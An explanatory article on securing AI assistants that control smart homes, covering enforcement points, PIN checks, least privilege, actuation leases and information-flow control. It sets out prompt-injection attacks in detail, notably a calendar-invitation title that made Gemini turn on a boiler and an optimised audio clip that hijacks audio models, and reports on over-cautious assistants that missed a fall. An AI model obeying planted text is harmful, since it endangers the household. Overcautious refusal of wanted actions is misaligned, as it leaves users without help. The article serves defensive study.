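# Securing AI assistants that control devices and homes: authentication, approval, stopping and revocation

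## What is an AI assistant that can act in a home, and where can a command be refused?

An AI assistant that can act in a home is software that takes a request in ordinary language and carries it out on accounts and devices, for example by sending a message, reading out a calendar, turning on a heater or unlocking a door. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict which words come next. The model can only produce text, but some of that text is a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Ordinary software then runs the function. When this changes something in the physical world, such as sliding back a bolt, engineers call it *actuation*.

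Earlier voice assistants matched phrases against a list of known commands, and some still do. One is the built-in agent in Home Assistant, an open-source program that runs a smart home from a computer in the house, though owners can replace that agent with a language model. A language model can handle much looser requests. For example, Google says a user can tell its assistant, Gemini, "The sun is too bright in the living room" to make it close the blinds. But nobody has written down beforehand which sentences lead to which actions, so an owner needs to know which components a request passes through before it reaches a device such as a lock, and which of them can refuse it. An *enforcement point* is a component outside the model that can refuse a tool call or a device command.

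In an example household, Ruth and Daniel live with their nine-year-old daughter, Ella, and a guest, Martin, is staying for two weeks. The home has a smart lock on the front door, a heater in the living room, and a camera in the hall. Ruth and Daniel share one messaging account, which the assistant can read and send from. Ruth is in the kitchen with flour on her hands when Martin rings the bell, and she says, "Unlock the front door."

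### From the microphone to the lock

A small unit in the kitchen listens for a wake word, records what follows and sends the sound to the home hub, the computer that coordinates the devices. The system now has more information about the person than at any later stage: the words, the sound of Ruth's voice and whatever the radio is playing. Home Assistant's *Assist pipelines* explains that the hub detects the wake word, turns speech into text, works out the intent and speaks a reply. The speech-to-text stage passes on only the detected text, so later stages don't receive the sound of Ruth's voice, though an identifier for the kitchen unit can accompany the request. Each type of failure has its own error code, such as no wake word before the time limit, no recognisable words or no agent available. None of the codes is for a person who isn't allowed to give the command, and the pipeline refuses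 nobody on that basis.

The language model then receives the text, along with the developer's instructions, the tools it can call and, usually, the state of the home. If all goes well, it responds with a tool call that names an unlocking function and the front door. It may instead decline or ask which door she means.

At the hub, Home Assistant receives the call as a tool name, a set of arguments and a unique identifier, along with context such as which device started the conversation. It checks the arguments against a schema, which describes the permitted values. Its standard interface for language models reaches only the devices that the owner has exposed to the assistant, and it permits no administrative tasks. Owners expose devices one by one so that a lock or a garage door does not respond to a voice command by accident, according to Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist*. The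 available tools can also depend on which device made the request, so a developer could withhold the unlocking tool from a unit beside an open window but offer it to the one in the kitchen. If Ruth and Daniel never exposed the lock, her request stops at the hub.

Other locks receive commands through the manufacturer's cloud service. Google's *Secondary User Verification* describes each message in the exchange. Google Assistant sends the lock maker's service a request containing a device number, the name of the command and the setting "lock: false". The service replies that it needs a PIN. The assistant asks Ruth for her security code and resends the request with the code included. The lock maker's service checks the code and either unlocks the door or has the assistant ask again. Google requires this PIN step for certification, for unlocking, for opening doors, garages, gates and windows,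 for switching cameras on or off, and for disarming alarms. Alexa works similarly, but Amazon keeps unlocking off until the owner enables it in the app.

In the last step, a controller sends the command to the lock, often over Matter, a common standard for smart-home devices. In an example from Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Interaction Model and interaction types*, the controller sends a message that a command will follow within five seconds, waits for the lock's acknowledgement, and then sends the unlock command with a PIN. The time limit is meant to prevent anyone from intercepting the command and using it later. The lock itself can also reject a command. One setting, described in matter.js' *node.behaviors.DoorLockInterface.Base*, determines whether a remote unlock needs a code. An owner can also put the lock in a privacy mode, in which the door unlocks only by hand from inside.

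By the time Ruth's request reaches the lock, it is only a command from a controller, perhaps with a code. The lock has no information about who spoke, in which room, or why. All the evidence about the speaker was picked up at the microphone, where nothing was known about the bolt, so no single point on the path has every fact needed for a good decision. Designers can carry proof of the person's identity down the path or ask for fresh proof lower down, as the PIN step does.

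If Ruth had used her phone, the outcome would have depended on the app. The Gemini phone app will not unlock a door; it opens the Google Home app, or offers a link, so that the user can do it there. A chat app such as Claude or ChatGPT can reach the same house through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI apps to outside tools. With the default settings in Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, an owner logs in with an administrator account and the app gets every set of tools, including one that can perform any action in the system. That set is not limited to the exposed devices. Claude asks before it uses a tool, unless the user has chosen to always allow it. Because an enforcement point protects only its own route, Daniel could keep the lock off the list for voice, connect a chat app with his administrator login, and end up with a door that the chat app can open but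 the kitchen unit cannot.

### Why the model is a poor final judge

The model at least receives Ruth's whole sentence, but the form in which the sentence arrives is one reason not to leave the decision to the model. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) reproduces a prompt from HomeBench, a test set for smart-home assistants. The prompt starts with rules (use only the methods provided, output "error_input" if the device does not exist), then gives the state of the house, such as a bedroom light at brightness 65, and ends with the user's request. All of this is one continuous text, and nothing sets the rule about refusing apart from the other sentences.

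An assistant that reads messages adds them to the same stream, including messages from people the household has never met. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Gemini plans a series of tasks and hands them to agents for mail, calendar, files and home devices. It shows that an attacker's calendar invitation could make Gemini turn on a boiler in the victim's home. Developers label the source of each piece of text and train models to distrust text from outside. The training makes such attacks less likely to succeed, but strangers can still add to the text the model acts on.

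Even without an attacker, nobody can fully predict a language model's output. The model usually picks each word from a range of likely ones, so the same request may lead to different tool calls on different days. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 85.2 per cent of all tasks, 94 per cent of simple single commands, and only 64 per cent of scheduling tasks. Newer models may well do better. If a household gave twenty simple commands a day and the 94 per cent success rate carried over, a little more than one would go wrong daily, which is tolerable when the device is a lamp.

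The simulator in *SMH-Bench* rejects any call that names a missing operation or an out-of-range value, and leaves the home unchanged. This check is a small but useful enforcement point. The simulator would still carry out a command to unlock the back door when Ruth meant the front, because that command is valid.

Rewording a request can't change the result of a fixed rule outside the model. Suppose that between ten at night and six in the morning, the hub refuses to unlock doors remotely without a code. The software checks the time and a field in the tool call, but never processes the message that led to the call, so clever phrasing doesn't help a stranger. *Device Context Protocol* (2026) proposes putting such checks into one program, a bridge between the model and the devices. Every call must include a *token*, a digital credential that lets its holder use stated powers for a limited time,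 and the bridge rejects values of the wrong type or outside the permitted range before anything reaches the device. Labels on tools are weaker. Home Assistant lets developers mark a tool as destructive or read-only, but these labels go to the model to help it choose. They restrict what can be done only when other software enforces them, as when an owner turns on the read-only option for outside apps.

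A model sometimes has context that fixed rules don't cover. For example, it might notice that a request to unlock the door at three in the morning follows a message from an unknown number. The model should therefore be able to refuse a command that the rules allow, but not to override a rule that forbids one. It should also be unable to satisfy a rule by itself. If Ruth's code stays in the conversation or in the assistant's memory after she has said it once, injected text might get the model to supply it, and the PIN check would no longer show that a person had given the code.

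### The basic terms

Below, the *actor* is the person or program that requests an action, and the *target* is the device, account or recipient that the action affects.

| Term | Meaning | In Ruth and Daniel's home |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Checking that an actor or target is who or what it claims to be | The system establishes that the voice asking for the door is Ruth's |
| Authorisation | Deciding whether an authenticated actor may take a given action on a given target | The system recognises Ella, and lets her dim the lights but not unlock the door |
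| Prompt injection | Text, sound or images in material the assistant processes that it wrongly follows as instructions | A message to the shared account contains an order to unlock the door, and the assistant obeys it while summarising the day's messages |
| Replay | Reusing a genuine earlier command, recording, credential or approval to cause an action again | Someone records Daniel's spoken request and plays it through the letterbox the next day |
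| Approval | A person's decision to let one described action, or a stated range of actions, go ahead | Daniel's phone asks whether to unlock the front door for Martin now, and he taps yes |
| Stop | Halting actions that are running or waiting | Ruth cancels a message that the assistant has queued and switches off the heater it has started |
| Revocation | Withdrawing a credential or permission so that nobody can use it again | Martin goes home, and Daniel deletes his door code |

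People easily confuse some of these. A correct PIN shows that someone has the code, but not that the person is Ruth. Stopping the assistant is also different from revoking its access. If Ruth stops the assistant but leaves its token valid, it can start again a minute later. If she withdraws the token, a heater that is already on may stay on. The smart-home agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) has to present a temporary token for every tool it uses, so the user can grant and withdraw its access immediately. The researchers kept critical devices out of their test home, so the test doesn't show whether the design works for something like a front door.

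### Who or what might cause harm

This household faces five sources of harm, which enter the path at different points. A stranger can send text to the model by messaging the shared account. The microphone can pick up anyone within earshot, whether Ella in a mischievous mood or a passer-by at an open window. A former resident, such as a lodger who moved out in spring, may still have a login or remember the door code. A compromised service, such as the lock maker's cloud after a break-in, can send commands to the lock without involving the model. Finally, the assistant may misunderstand Ruth even when nobody means any harm.

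No single check deals with all five. A PIN stops the passer-by, and it stops the stranger's message as long as the model has no copy of the PIN, but the lodger may know it. In Google's scheme the lock maker's service checks the PIN, so an attacker who controls that service can skip the check. Then only a code that the lock itself requires can stop the attacker. If the assistant misunderstands which door Ruth means, she will give the correct PIN and unlock the wrong door unless the assistant names the door when it asks. In Google's sample dialogue, the assistant asks only for the PIN.

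### Three kinds of action

The assistant can send messages, disclose data, and move physical things, and these actions differ in how reversible they are. Some messaging services let the sender delete a message, but Daniel's employer may have read it by then. Disclosure can't be reversed, so no command can take back footage from the hall camera once a stranger has it. Most physical commands have an opposite, but reversing the command may leave its consequences in place. For example, the assistant can relock a door within seconds, but that doesn't remove someone who has already walked in.

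Nassi and colleagues reflected this difference in how they rated attacks against Gemini users. They count switching a light or deleting a meeting as a minor disruption because the user can easily fix it. For physical safety, they rate turning on a boiler as moderate and opening a window as severe, since a burglar could climb in. For privacy, they rate stealing emails and capturing live video of the user as critical, the highest level.

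Opposite commands to the same device may need different treatment. Google requires a PIN to unlock a door or disarm an alarm, but not to lock the door or arm the alarm. A *consequential action* is one that would cause serious or hard-to-undo harm if it were unwanted. Unlocking a door is a clear example, but switching on a heater is harder to classify. The Gemini app will switch heaters on and off on request, while Google warns users not to rely on it where a failure to start or stop could injure someone. An hour of unwanted heat does little harm, but a heater that runs all night beside a curtain could burn the house down, and the same tool call can start the heater in both cases.

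## How does text from a stranger become a command to a device?

A stranger can trigger the tool call that starts Ruth and Daniel's heater without a login and without speaking to the assistant. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the assistant. In an *indirect* one, the instructions are inside something the assistant reads, such as an email or a calendar entry, while working on someone else's honest request. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes this as a mismatch of authority, because the email's author can influence what the assistant does, as Ruth can, but doesn't have her right to direct it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to the continuous text described earlier, which mixes developers' instructions with outsiders' data.

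The attacker doesn't have to be present when the heater comes on. But *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) points out that an attacker who plants text cannot control when an assistant reads it, or whether one ever does. The attacker will therefore look for something to plant it in that the victim asks about every day.

### The calendar invitation

Nassi and colleagues attacked Gemini through Google Calendar by putting the injected text in the title of a meeting invitation. They needed only the victim's email address. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. Under the first setting, the title enters the calendar without any action by the victim.

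Suppose Ruth uses that setting and asks Gemini what she has on this week. The orchestrator, the model that plans Gemini's work, passes the question to a calendar agent, which returns her events, including the stranger's title. Google had barred agents from starting other agents and kept each agent's working text private. But the orchestrator needs the calendar agent's output to answer Ruth, and the orchestrator can start any agent. So the title reached the one component that could hand a task to the Google Home agent.

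The injected text delayed the action until the victim made an ordinary reply. When the victim thanked Gemini for reading out the events, the orchestrator started the Home agent, which turned on the boiler. Similar invitations opened the windows and turned on the lights. The delay helps the attacker because a check of only the latest exchange would cover the thanks and the boiler command but not the injected text that connects them, which came one step earlier.

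The study covers 14 scenarios in five classes, across the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant. The attacks on home devices used the mobile app.

| Class of attack | What the injected text affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation | Google Assistant reads out abuse when the user asks about meetings |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Facts the assistant saves for later conversations | The assistant keeps repeating false information |
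| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text | The calendar agent deletes a meeting |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent | The Home agent opens a window |
| Automatic app invocation | Another app on an Android phone | Zoom opens and streams video of the user |

The study's main strength is that the researchers attacked Google's live products, using only their own accounts. But they report demonstrations without success rates, so the study shows that a meeting title could turn on a boiler but not how often the attempt would fail. Two scenarios have less evidence. For disinformation, the paper relies on an earlier demonstration by another researcher. It also describes a worm, an email that would spread itself to the victim's contacts, as something attackers could build by extending the theft of email subjects.

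According to the paper, 73 per cent of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Each rating combines the scale of harm described earlier with the likelihood of an attack. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3 for factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation time an attacker needs. Nearly every scenario is rated "very likely", because a laptop, a computing graduate's skills and less than a day's work are enough. The paper's list puts ten of the 14 scenarios at high or above, which is 71 per cent. The 73 per cent figure may come from counting the Zoom attack twice, since it appears in two versions, one by invitation and one by email. That would give 11 of 15.

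Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In its reply, printed in the paper, Google called the techniques theoretical, although the researchers had carried them out on its products. Google then extended user confirmation to more sensitive operations, including device control. It also tightened its handling of suspicious links and added a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, to filter out malicious instructions. Google says the defences worked when it reran the original attacks with many variations, but this was an internal test.

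The researchers' lower estimate of the remaining risk, from very low to medium, is a judgement about defences that they propose themselves, not a retest of Gemini after the changes described above. For example, the assistant would process a request twice, with and without the outside data, and ask the user to confirm if the results differed. It would also refuse to start other agents once it had read outside data. The researchers reason that an attacker would then need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of specialised processors, details of the defences and months of work. On their marking scheme this gives seven points across six factors, an average of 1.17, and anything below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". The lower estimate therefore depends heavily on a few rough guesses about the attacker. One more point on any factor would make the attacks "moderately likely" and raise the six scenarios now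 rated medium, including the opened windows, to high.

### Other text that reaches the assistant

Email subjects and the names of shared files reach Gemini much as meeting titles do. If the injected text gets the assistant to save something in its long-term memory, the effect can outlast the conversation, so deleting the message may not undo it.

With notifications, the attacker doesn't need Ruth to ask a question. Nassi and colleagues warn about assistants that process incoming data automatically, such as Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications as messages arrive. In 2026, an attack on Gemini's confirmation step came through notifications. Nassi and colleagues also warn about untargeted attacks, such as a fake restaurant on Google Maps with instructions hidden in its name, which could reach anyone nearby who asks an assistant where to eat.

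Injected text can change what a device does without looking like an order. *Beyond Instruction Override* studies attacks that tamper with the user's task and finds that some defences have no effect on some forms of influence. Suppose Daniel asks the assistant to warm the guest room before Martin arrives, and a message from an unknown number says Martin is now coming at two in the morning. The assistant might run the heater at night because of a stranger's false statement, and a filter that searches messages for commands would miss it because the message contains no command.

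### Sound and images in the room

Some assistants now feed sound straight into the model instead of converting it to text first. This gives attackers a channel that people can't easily inspect. Chen, Wang and colleagues altered recordings to make a model produce a response of the attacker's choice, which could be a tool call (*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026). The altered recordings sounded like ordinary speech, noise or music with a slight echo.

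The attacker starts with a harmless clip of about 15 seconds and works out which small changes make the chosen response more probable, then repeats this two or three thousand times. The quantity to reduce is

L_total = L_adv + α L_pen + β L_att

L_adv is large when the chosen response is improbable. The researchers averaged it over 100 sample requests because an attacker can't know what the user will ask. To keep the changes hard to hear, L_pen grows as the clip differs more from a naturally echoing version of the original. L_att penalises clips that receive too little of the model's attention, a measure of how much each part of the input influences the next word. The constants α and β set the balance between the three terms.

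Across 13 models, average success rates were between 79 and 96 per cent on requests that the researchers hadn't used in preparing the clips. The clips mostly failed on one older model, SpeechGPT. Three of the models could use tools, and the clips made them run searches, download files and email the user's calendar to an outsider. The calendar attack worked only 59 per cent of the time on Voxtral-Mini, largely because the model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. The researchers then sent clips that had worked on their own copies of the models to commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, and between 41 and 65 per cent caused tool misuse.

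Chen and colleagues supplied the sound as data instead of playing it through a loudspeaker to a microphone in a room, and they tested no home devices, so their results don't show that a radio can control the devices in Ruth's kitchen. They also needed access to the internals of the target model or a closely related one. A more realistic case is a doctored voice message that Daniel asks the assistant to summarise. In a Home Assistant pipeline like the one described earlier, the language model receives only text, so the attacker would have to fool the speech recogniser, which is a different technical problem.

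An assistant can mistake speech from a television or a conversation between two people in the room for a command, even when nobody intends harm. To test whether assistants can tell such sounds and images from real commands, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 scenarios for *PromptShield Home*. They acted out and filmed 17 of them in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. The other two were still images that tested only whether a model could tell if a room was occupied. In each filmed scene, a system had to carry out a proposed action, block it or ask the user. Fourteen scenes called for no action, and three of those presented speech or text from a screen as a command. The remaining three scenes called for action; two contained clear commands and one showed a real fall.

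Zhang and colleagues annotated each of the 17 scenes and, without running any detectors, concluded that simple ones, which react to a wake word, a posture or a phrase on a screen, would have acted in all of them. AI models that processed the video tended instead to miss wanted actions. A single model completed none of the three wanted actions, and every arrangement of models the researchers tried missed the fall. Most arrangements acted wrongly in at most one of the other 14 scenes, but adding an automatic transcript of the speech raised that number to four. One model that processed sound and video together changed its decision in 16 of the 17 scenes across five repeat runs, so its frequent requests for confirmation probably didn't reflect good judgement.

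The study used three injection scenes and fairly small models, so it can't show how often the best assistants of 2026 would obey commands from a television. It does show that a low rate of unsafe actions is good only if the assistant also does what its owner asks. A system that never acted would have scored 82 per cent for accuracy in this test, as high as the best real system, but it would have left someone on the floor after a fall.

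### How well current models resist

The best models of mid-2026 resist planted text much better than their predecessors. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic published from a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with a probability of 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The figure was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. It also cites OpenAI's statement that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

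Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another test, of coding agents (programs that write and run software for a user). In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks whether each tool call fits what the user asked for, and other checks scan incoming content for injected instructions. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, 5.83 per cent succeeded in Auto-review mode, which also checks actions automatically, and 19.03 per cent succeeded in Full Access mode. In a real setting, a successful attack would have meant something like stolen data, fraud or phishing.

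Anthropic commissioned and published the evaluation, and its models performed best, though Trajectory Labs did not show Anthropic the scenarios beforehand. The test covered the versions available on 17 July 2026, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. Even with permission checks off, an average of only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so most of the gap between the companies seems to come from the models rather than auto mode. The published results do not include how many legitimate tasks each agent completed, which matters given the over-cautious behaviour in PromptShield Home.

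The attackers had also tuned their texts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among those tested. This makes the comparison hard to interpret, because the texts might have suited the newer Claude models through shared ancestry, or Anthropic might already have fixed the weaknesses the texts relied on. Attacks also often work less well on a different model from the one they were tuned against. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large competition in which attacks faced significant barriers to transferring between open-source models and the most advanced ones. The zero therefore measures only how the new models handle attacks that were tuned against a predecessor rather than against them.

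No home devices were involved either, which may soon matter. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on several plans. If Daniel has connected one of these apps to the home hub, the classifier may then review a command to the heater instead of him.

### Attackers who adapt and retry

Even for attacks like those tested, zero successes in 720 attempts don't show that the success rate is zero. If all the attempts were independent, a true rate of up to about 0.4 per cent would fit the result at the 95 per cent confidence level. But the 720 attempts were repeats of 72 scenarios. If repeats of a scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 4 per cent.

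Retrying raises the attacker's chances further. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Published results for successive Claude models show this effect in practice. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The tests differ, so the rows are not directly comparable.

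| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Success with more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% with 10; 63% with 100 |
| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

For Opus 4.5, the formula would predict a 99 per cent chance of success with 100 attempts, well above the measured 63 per cent. Attempts are evidently not independent. In some scenarios an attack succeeds within a few attempts, while in others many attempts fail. Ruth and Daniel therefore can't learn much about their own home from an average, because they don't know which group it belongs to.

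Published attack success rates can also measure different things. Anthropic gave an attacker who learns from failures 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments. With Anthropic's improved safeguards, 1.4 per cent of the attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. The chance that a persistent attacker succeeds at least once in an environment could be much higher than this per-attempt rate.

A fixed test also can't measure what happens when attackers study the defence. Chen and colleagues' best detector for doctored audio caught 93 per cent of the clips. When they designed clips to evade it, it caught 69 per cent, and the clips' success in controlling the model fell by no more than 10 percentage points. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a similar test on the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions to find ones that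 it would miss. According to Anthropic, the miss rate was 12 per cent and fell to 7 per cent after improvements. These attacks were deliberately extreme and differed from the ones in Trajectory Labs' test, so the 7 per cent doesn't contradict the zero there, but the classifier clearly has gaps that a determined tester can find.

Results don't carry over well from one setting to another, either. VentureBeat reports that 78.6 per cent of persistent attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a graphical interface, but none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. A home assistant handles different requests with different tools, so a good score in a browser is weak evidence of how well it would resist attacks.

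The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the calendar study in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) and argued that language models cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data, so nobody can block these attacks as a class. The lower attack success rates of 2026 are grounds for less pessimism, but they don't refute his argument, because no rule forces a model that usually ignores planted text to ignore it every time.

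An attacker can set up an account with the same assistant, practise there, and send Ruth only the version that works. Practising on Ruth herself would be harder, because the attacker can't see whether her heater came on and a dozen odd invitations would make her suspicious. Injected text has to fit the target's tools and records, so an unusual set-up has some protection, but a popular assistant with default settings has very little. Sending the text to more people takes almost no extra effort. If the 0.2 per cent rate for Opus 5 applied to home assistants, a single invitation sent to 10,000 homes would work in about 20 of them.

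## How can an assistant's powers be limited before anything goes wrong?

If a planted invitation works in 20 homes out of 10,000, the consequences in those 20 depend on the tools the assistant has there. A hijacked assistant can start a heater only if it has a tool for doing so. Under the principle security engineers call *least privilege*, a program should have only the powers its job requires. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to AI agents. It assumes that each request has a smallest set of tool calls, including their arguments, that would satisfy it, and defines any call outside that set as a *privilege escalation*. If Ruth asks what she has on this week, the set contains only a call to read her calendar, so starting the boiler would be a privilege escalation.

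Nobody can enforce that definition directly, because the software would have to determine exactly what Ruth meant. Ji and colleagues concede that the smallest set is often unknown in advance, so designers use looser limits that they can write down beforehand.

### Leaving out devices and functions

An assistant can't misuse a device it can't reach. In Home Assistant, the owner opens the voice assistant settings, picks a device and ticks which assistants may control it: Home Assistant's own (called Assist), Google Assistant or Alexa. Ruth could let Assist run the heater and keep it from Alexa. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* says that nothing is exposed until the owner chooses it, and recommends exposing only the bare minimum for speed and cost, since every extra device name lengthens the text the model has to process. Even owners who never think about attackers therefore have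 a reason to keep the list short. They should still check what is on it, because one user complained in a forum post, *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)*, that more than 300 items were exposed by default.

These settings control which devices the assistant can use, but not what it can do with them. Once the front-door lock is on the list, the assistant can both lock and unlock it, although only unlocking could let a burglar in. A script, which is a saved sequence of actions, can get around this, because Home Assistant turns each exposed script into a tool that the model can call. Ruth and Daniel could keep the lock off the list and expose a script that only locks the door. But exposing a script lets the model trigger everything in it, so a script called "bedtime" that locks the door, turns down the heater and opens a window would let the model do all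 three at once.

By default, outside chat apps can reach beyond the list of exposed devices. Clubic's *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison* (2026) reports that version 2026.10, released on 7 October 2026, lets users connect such an app in a few clicks, and that new installations share every available tool set, including any added later. The list restricts only the set called Device control, although Clubic tells readers that device permissions still apply. To keep the app within that list, Daniel could give it the separate web address that Home Assistant provides for Device control, which is also the only separate address that works without an administrator account. He doesn't need this step when Claude is the home's built-in conversation agent, because Claude then controls the home through Device control, as Home Assistant's *Anthropic* explains. The read-only option applies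 only to the main address, not to the separate ones.

### One heater, two tools

If the heater is on the list, the next thing to limit is what the assistant can tell it to do. Nous Research's *Home Assistant Integration* documents a very general tool, written for the company's Hermes Agent. The model supplies a type of device, an action, usually the name of a device, and any further values. The tool can set a thermostat to 22 degrees, open a garage door or turn a lamp blue. It blocks six categories of action that could run code on the hub, shut it down or send web requests from it, and it checks that device names have the right form. These checks protect the hub more than the household. Locks are not in the blocked categories, and the tool accepts 35 degrees as well as 22, so any temperature limit has to come from the heater or from Home Assistant itself.

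Daniel could replace this with a tool that only sets the target temperature in the living room. It accepts a single number. The hub rejects anything outside 16 to 23 degrees and allows at most three changes an hour. The comparison below is based on these rules, not on a test.

| What an attacker wants | With a tool that accepts any setting | With 16 to 23 degrees and three changes an hour |
|---|---|---|
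| To overheat the room | The heater's own maximum | 23 degrees |
| To let the pipes freeze while the family is away | Switch the heater off | Not possible; 16 degrees is the lowest target |
| To wear out the heater by switching it constantly | Hundreds of changes an hour | About 72 changes a day |
| To run up the bill | Heat an empty house to the maximum | Heat an empty house to 23 degrees |
| To run the heater while everyone is asleep | Possible | Possible |
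| To stop Ruth from choosing the temperature | Reverse each change she makes | Use up the three changes so that the hub refuses hers |
| To reach another device | Possible if the general tool also covers that device | Not possible |

The limits help most against extremes. They don't protect against the heater beside the curtain, since a target of 23 degrees can keep it running all night in a cold room. Daniel also needs to limit when or how long the assistant can run the heater, such as by blocking it from heating after eleven at night or capping each run at two hours. If the assistant can't start another run, the two-hour cap also reduces the most energy an attacker could waste with a two-kilowatt heater in an eight-hour night from 16 kilowatt-hours to 4.

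The rate limit could also stop Ruth from adjusting the heater once the allowed changes are used up. The hub can avoid this by counting only the assistant's changes and leaving the wall dial unrestricted. It should keep one count for the heater across all conversations and tools. Otherwise, injected text could cause the assistant to make three more changes by starting a new chat or calling a "film night" script that also sets the temperature.

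Developers can also narrow tools by having the model choose among registered rooms, devices and operations instead of composing commands freely. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (Zhou, 2026) reviews one such home design, Trail, which also declines an instruction when its confidence is low. This helps with misheard requests, but the model can still choose the wrong registered device with high confidence.

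### A permission for each command

A temperature range that Daniel sets in October still applies in March, whatever the household is doing. A narrower approach is to grant permission for one command, shortly before it runs. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a smart-home prototype built on this principle. A root agent divides the user's request into tasks. Manager agents turn the tasks into device commands, one through Home Assistant and another by operating apps on an Android phone. A fourth agent, the librarian, keeps a shared record of the home in Git, which gives every recorded state its own version number.

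The managers have no standing right to operate anything. For each change, the root agent checks a policy file and issues an *actuation lease*, a permission for a device action that expires unless it is renewed. The adapter, a small ordinary program that passes commands to the device, rejects a command if its lease is missing, has expired, doesn't cover the command or is tied to an old version of the record.

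Each lease has seven fields. Suppose Ruth has asked for a warmer living room:

| Field | In this example | Bad command it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager for Home Assistant devices | The phone manager uses a lease issued to its colleague |
| Device | The living-room heater | The manager uses the lease to heat the guest room |
| Operation and parameter range | Set a target from 16 to 23 degrees | The manager sets 30 degrees |
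| State version | The home as recorded at 7.02 pm | The manager acts on a plan made before Daniel opened the windows |
| Policy version | The household's rules as they stood at 7.02 pm | The manager relies on a rule that Ruth has since tightened |
| Expiry | 7.05 pm | A delayed command arrives at midnight |
| Reason | "Ruth asked for a warmer room" | None; it helps people who later read the log |

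The first field depends on the adapter authenticating the manager that presents the lease. The fourth is unusual because it records what was true when the root agent agreed to the lease, while most permissions record only what someone may do.

Zhan and colleagues tested the prototype on about ten real devices, including lights, speakers, a camera and a television, but no lock or heater. They restarted a manager halfway through and had it resend an old command with its old lease. The system rejected these stale commands in all five trials. It also rejected expired or invalid leases five times out of five, and it refused no valid command. Checking a lease took less than a hundredth of a millisecond in at least 95 per cent of cases. The median request took eight seconds in total, mostly spent waiting for the language models.

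With only five trials, a check that missed 45 per cent of bad commands would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching them all. The small number matters less here than it would for a model, because comparing version numbers and dates gives the same answer each time, so the trials mainly show that the researchers had connected the parts correctly. They don't show how the design would work in a busier house. If every recorded event advanced the state version, one person switching on a lamp could invalidate a heater lease that was still in transit.

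The larger weakness is that the root agent, which issues the leases, runs on a language model. Zhan and colleagues assume that agents may crash but won't turn hostile, and they leave hijacked agents and replay attacks out of scope. If a meeting title misled the root agent into thinking Ruth wanted a window open, the agent could issue a lease with all seven fields filled in correctly, as long as the policy let a manager open windows. HearthNet is therefore better evidence about late and misdirected commands than about malicious ones.

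### Following data to its destination

A lease would also do little to stop a data leak. A command to email footage from the hall camera can be recent, correctly addressed and within its permitted range, and still send the footage to a stranger. A system with *information-flow control* labels each piece of data by origin and sensitivity when it arrives, carries the labels through every step, and checks them before any data leaves.

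When the assistant combines two pieces of data, x and y, into a new one, z, the result is as sensitive as the more sensitive piece and as trustworthy as the less trustworthy one:

sensitivity(z) = max(sensitivity(x), sensitivity(y))

trust(z) = min(trust(x), trust(y))

The system sends z to a destination d only if sensitivity(z) ≤ clearance(d).

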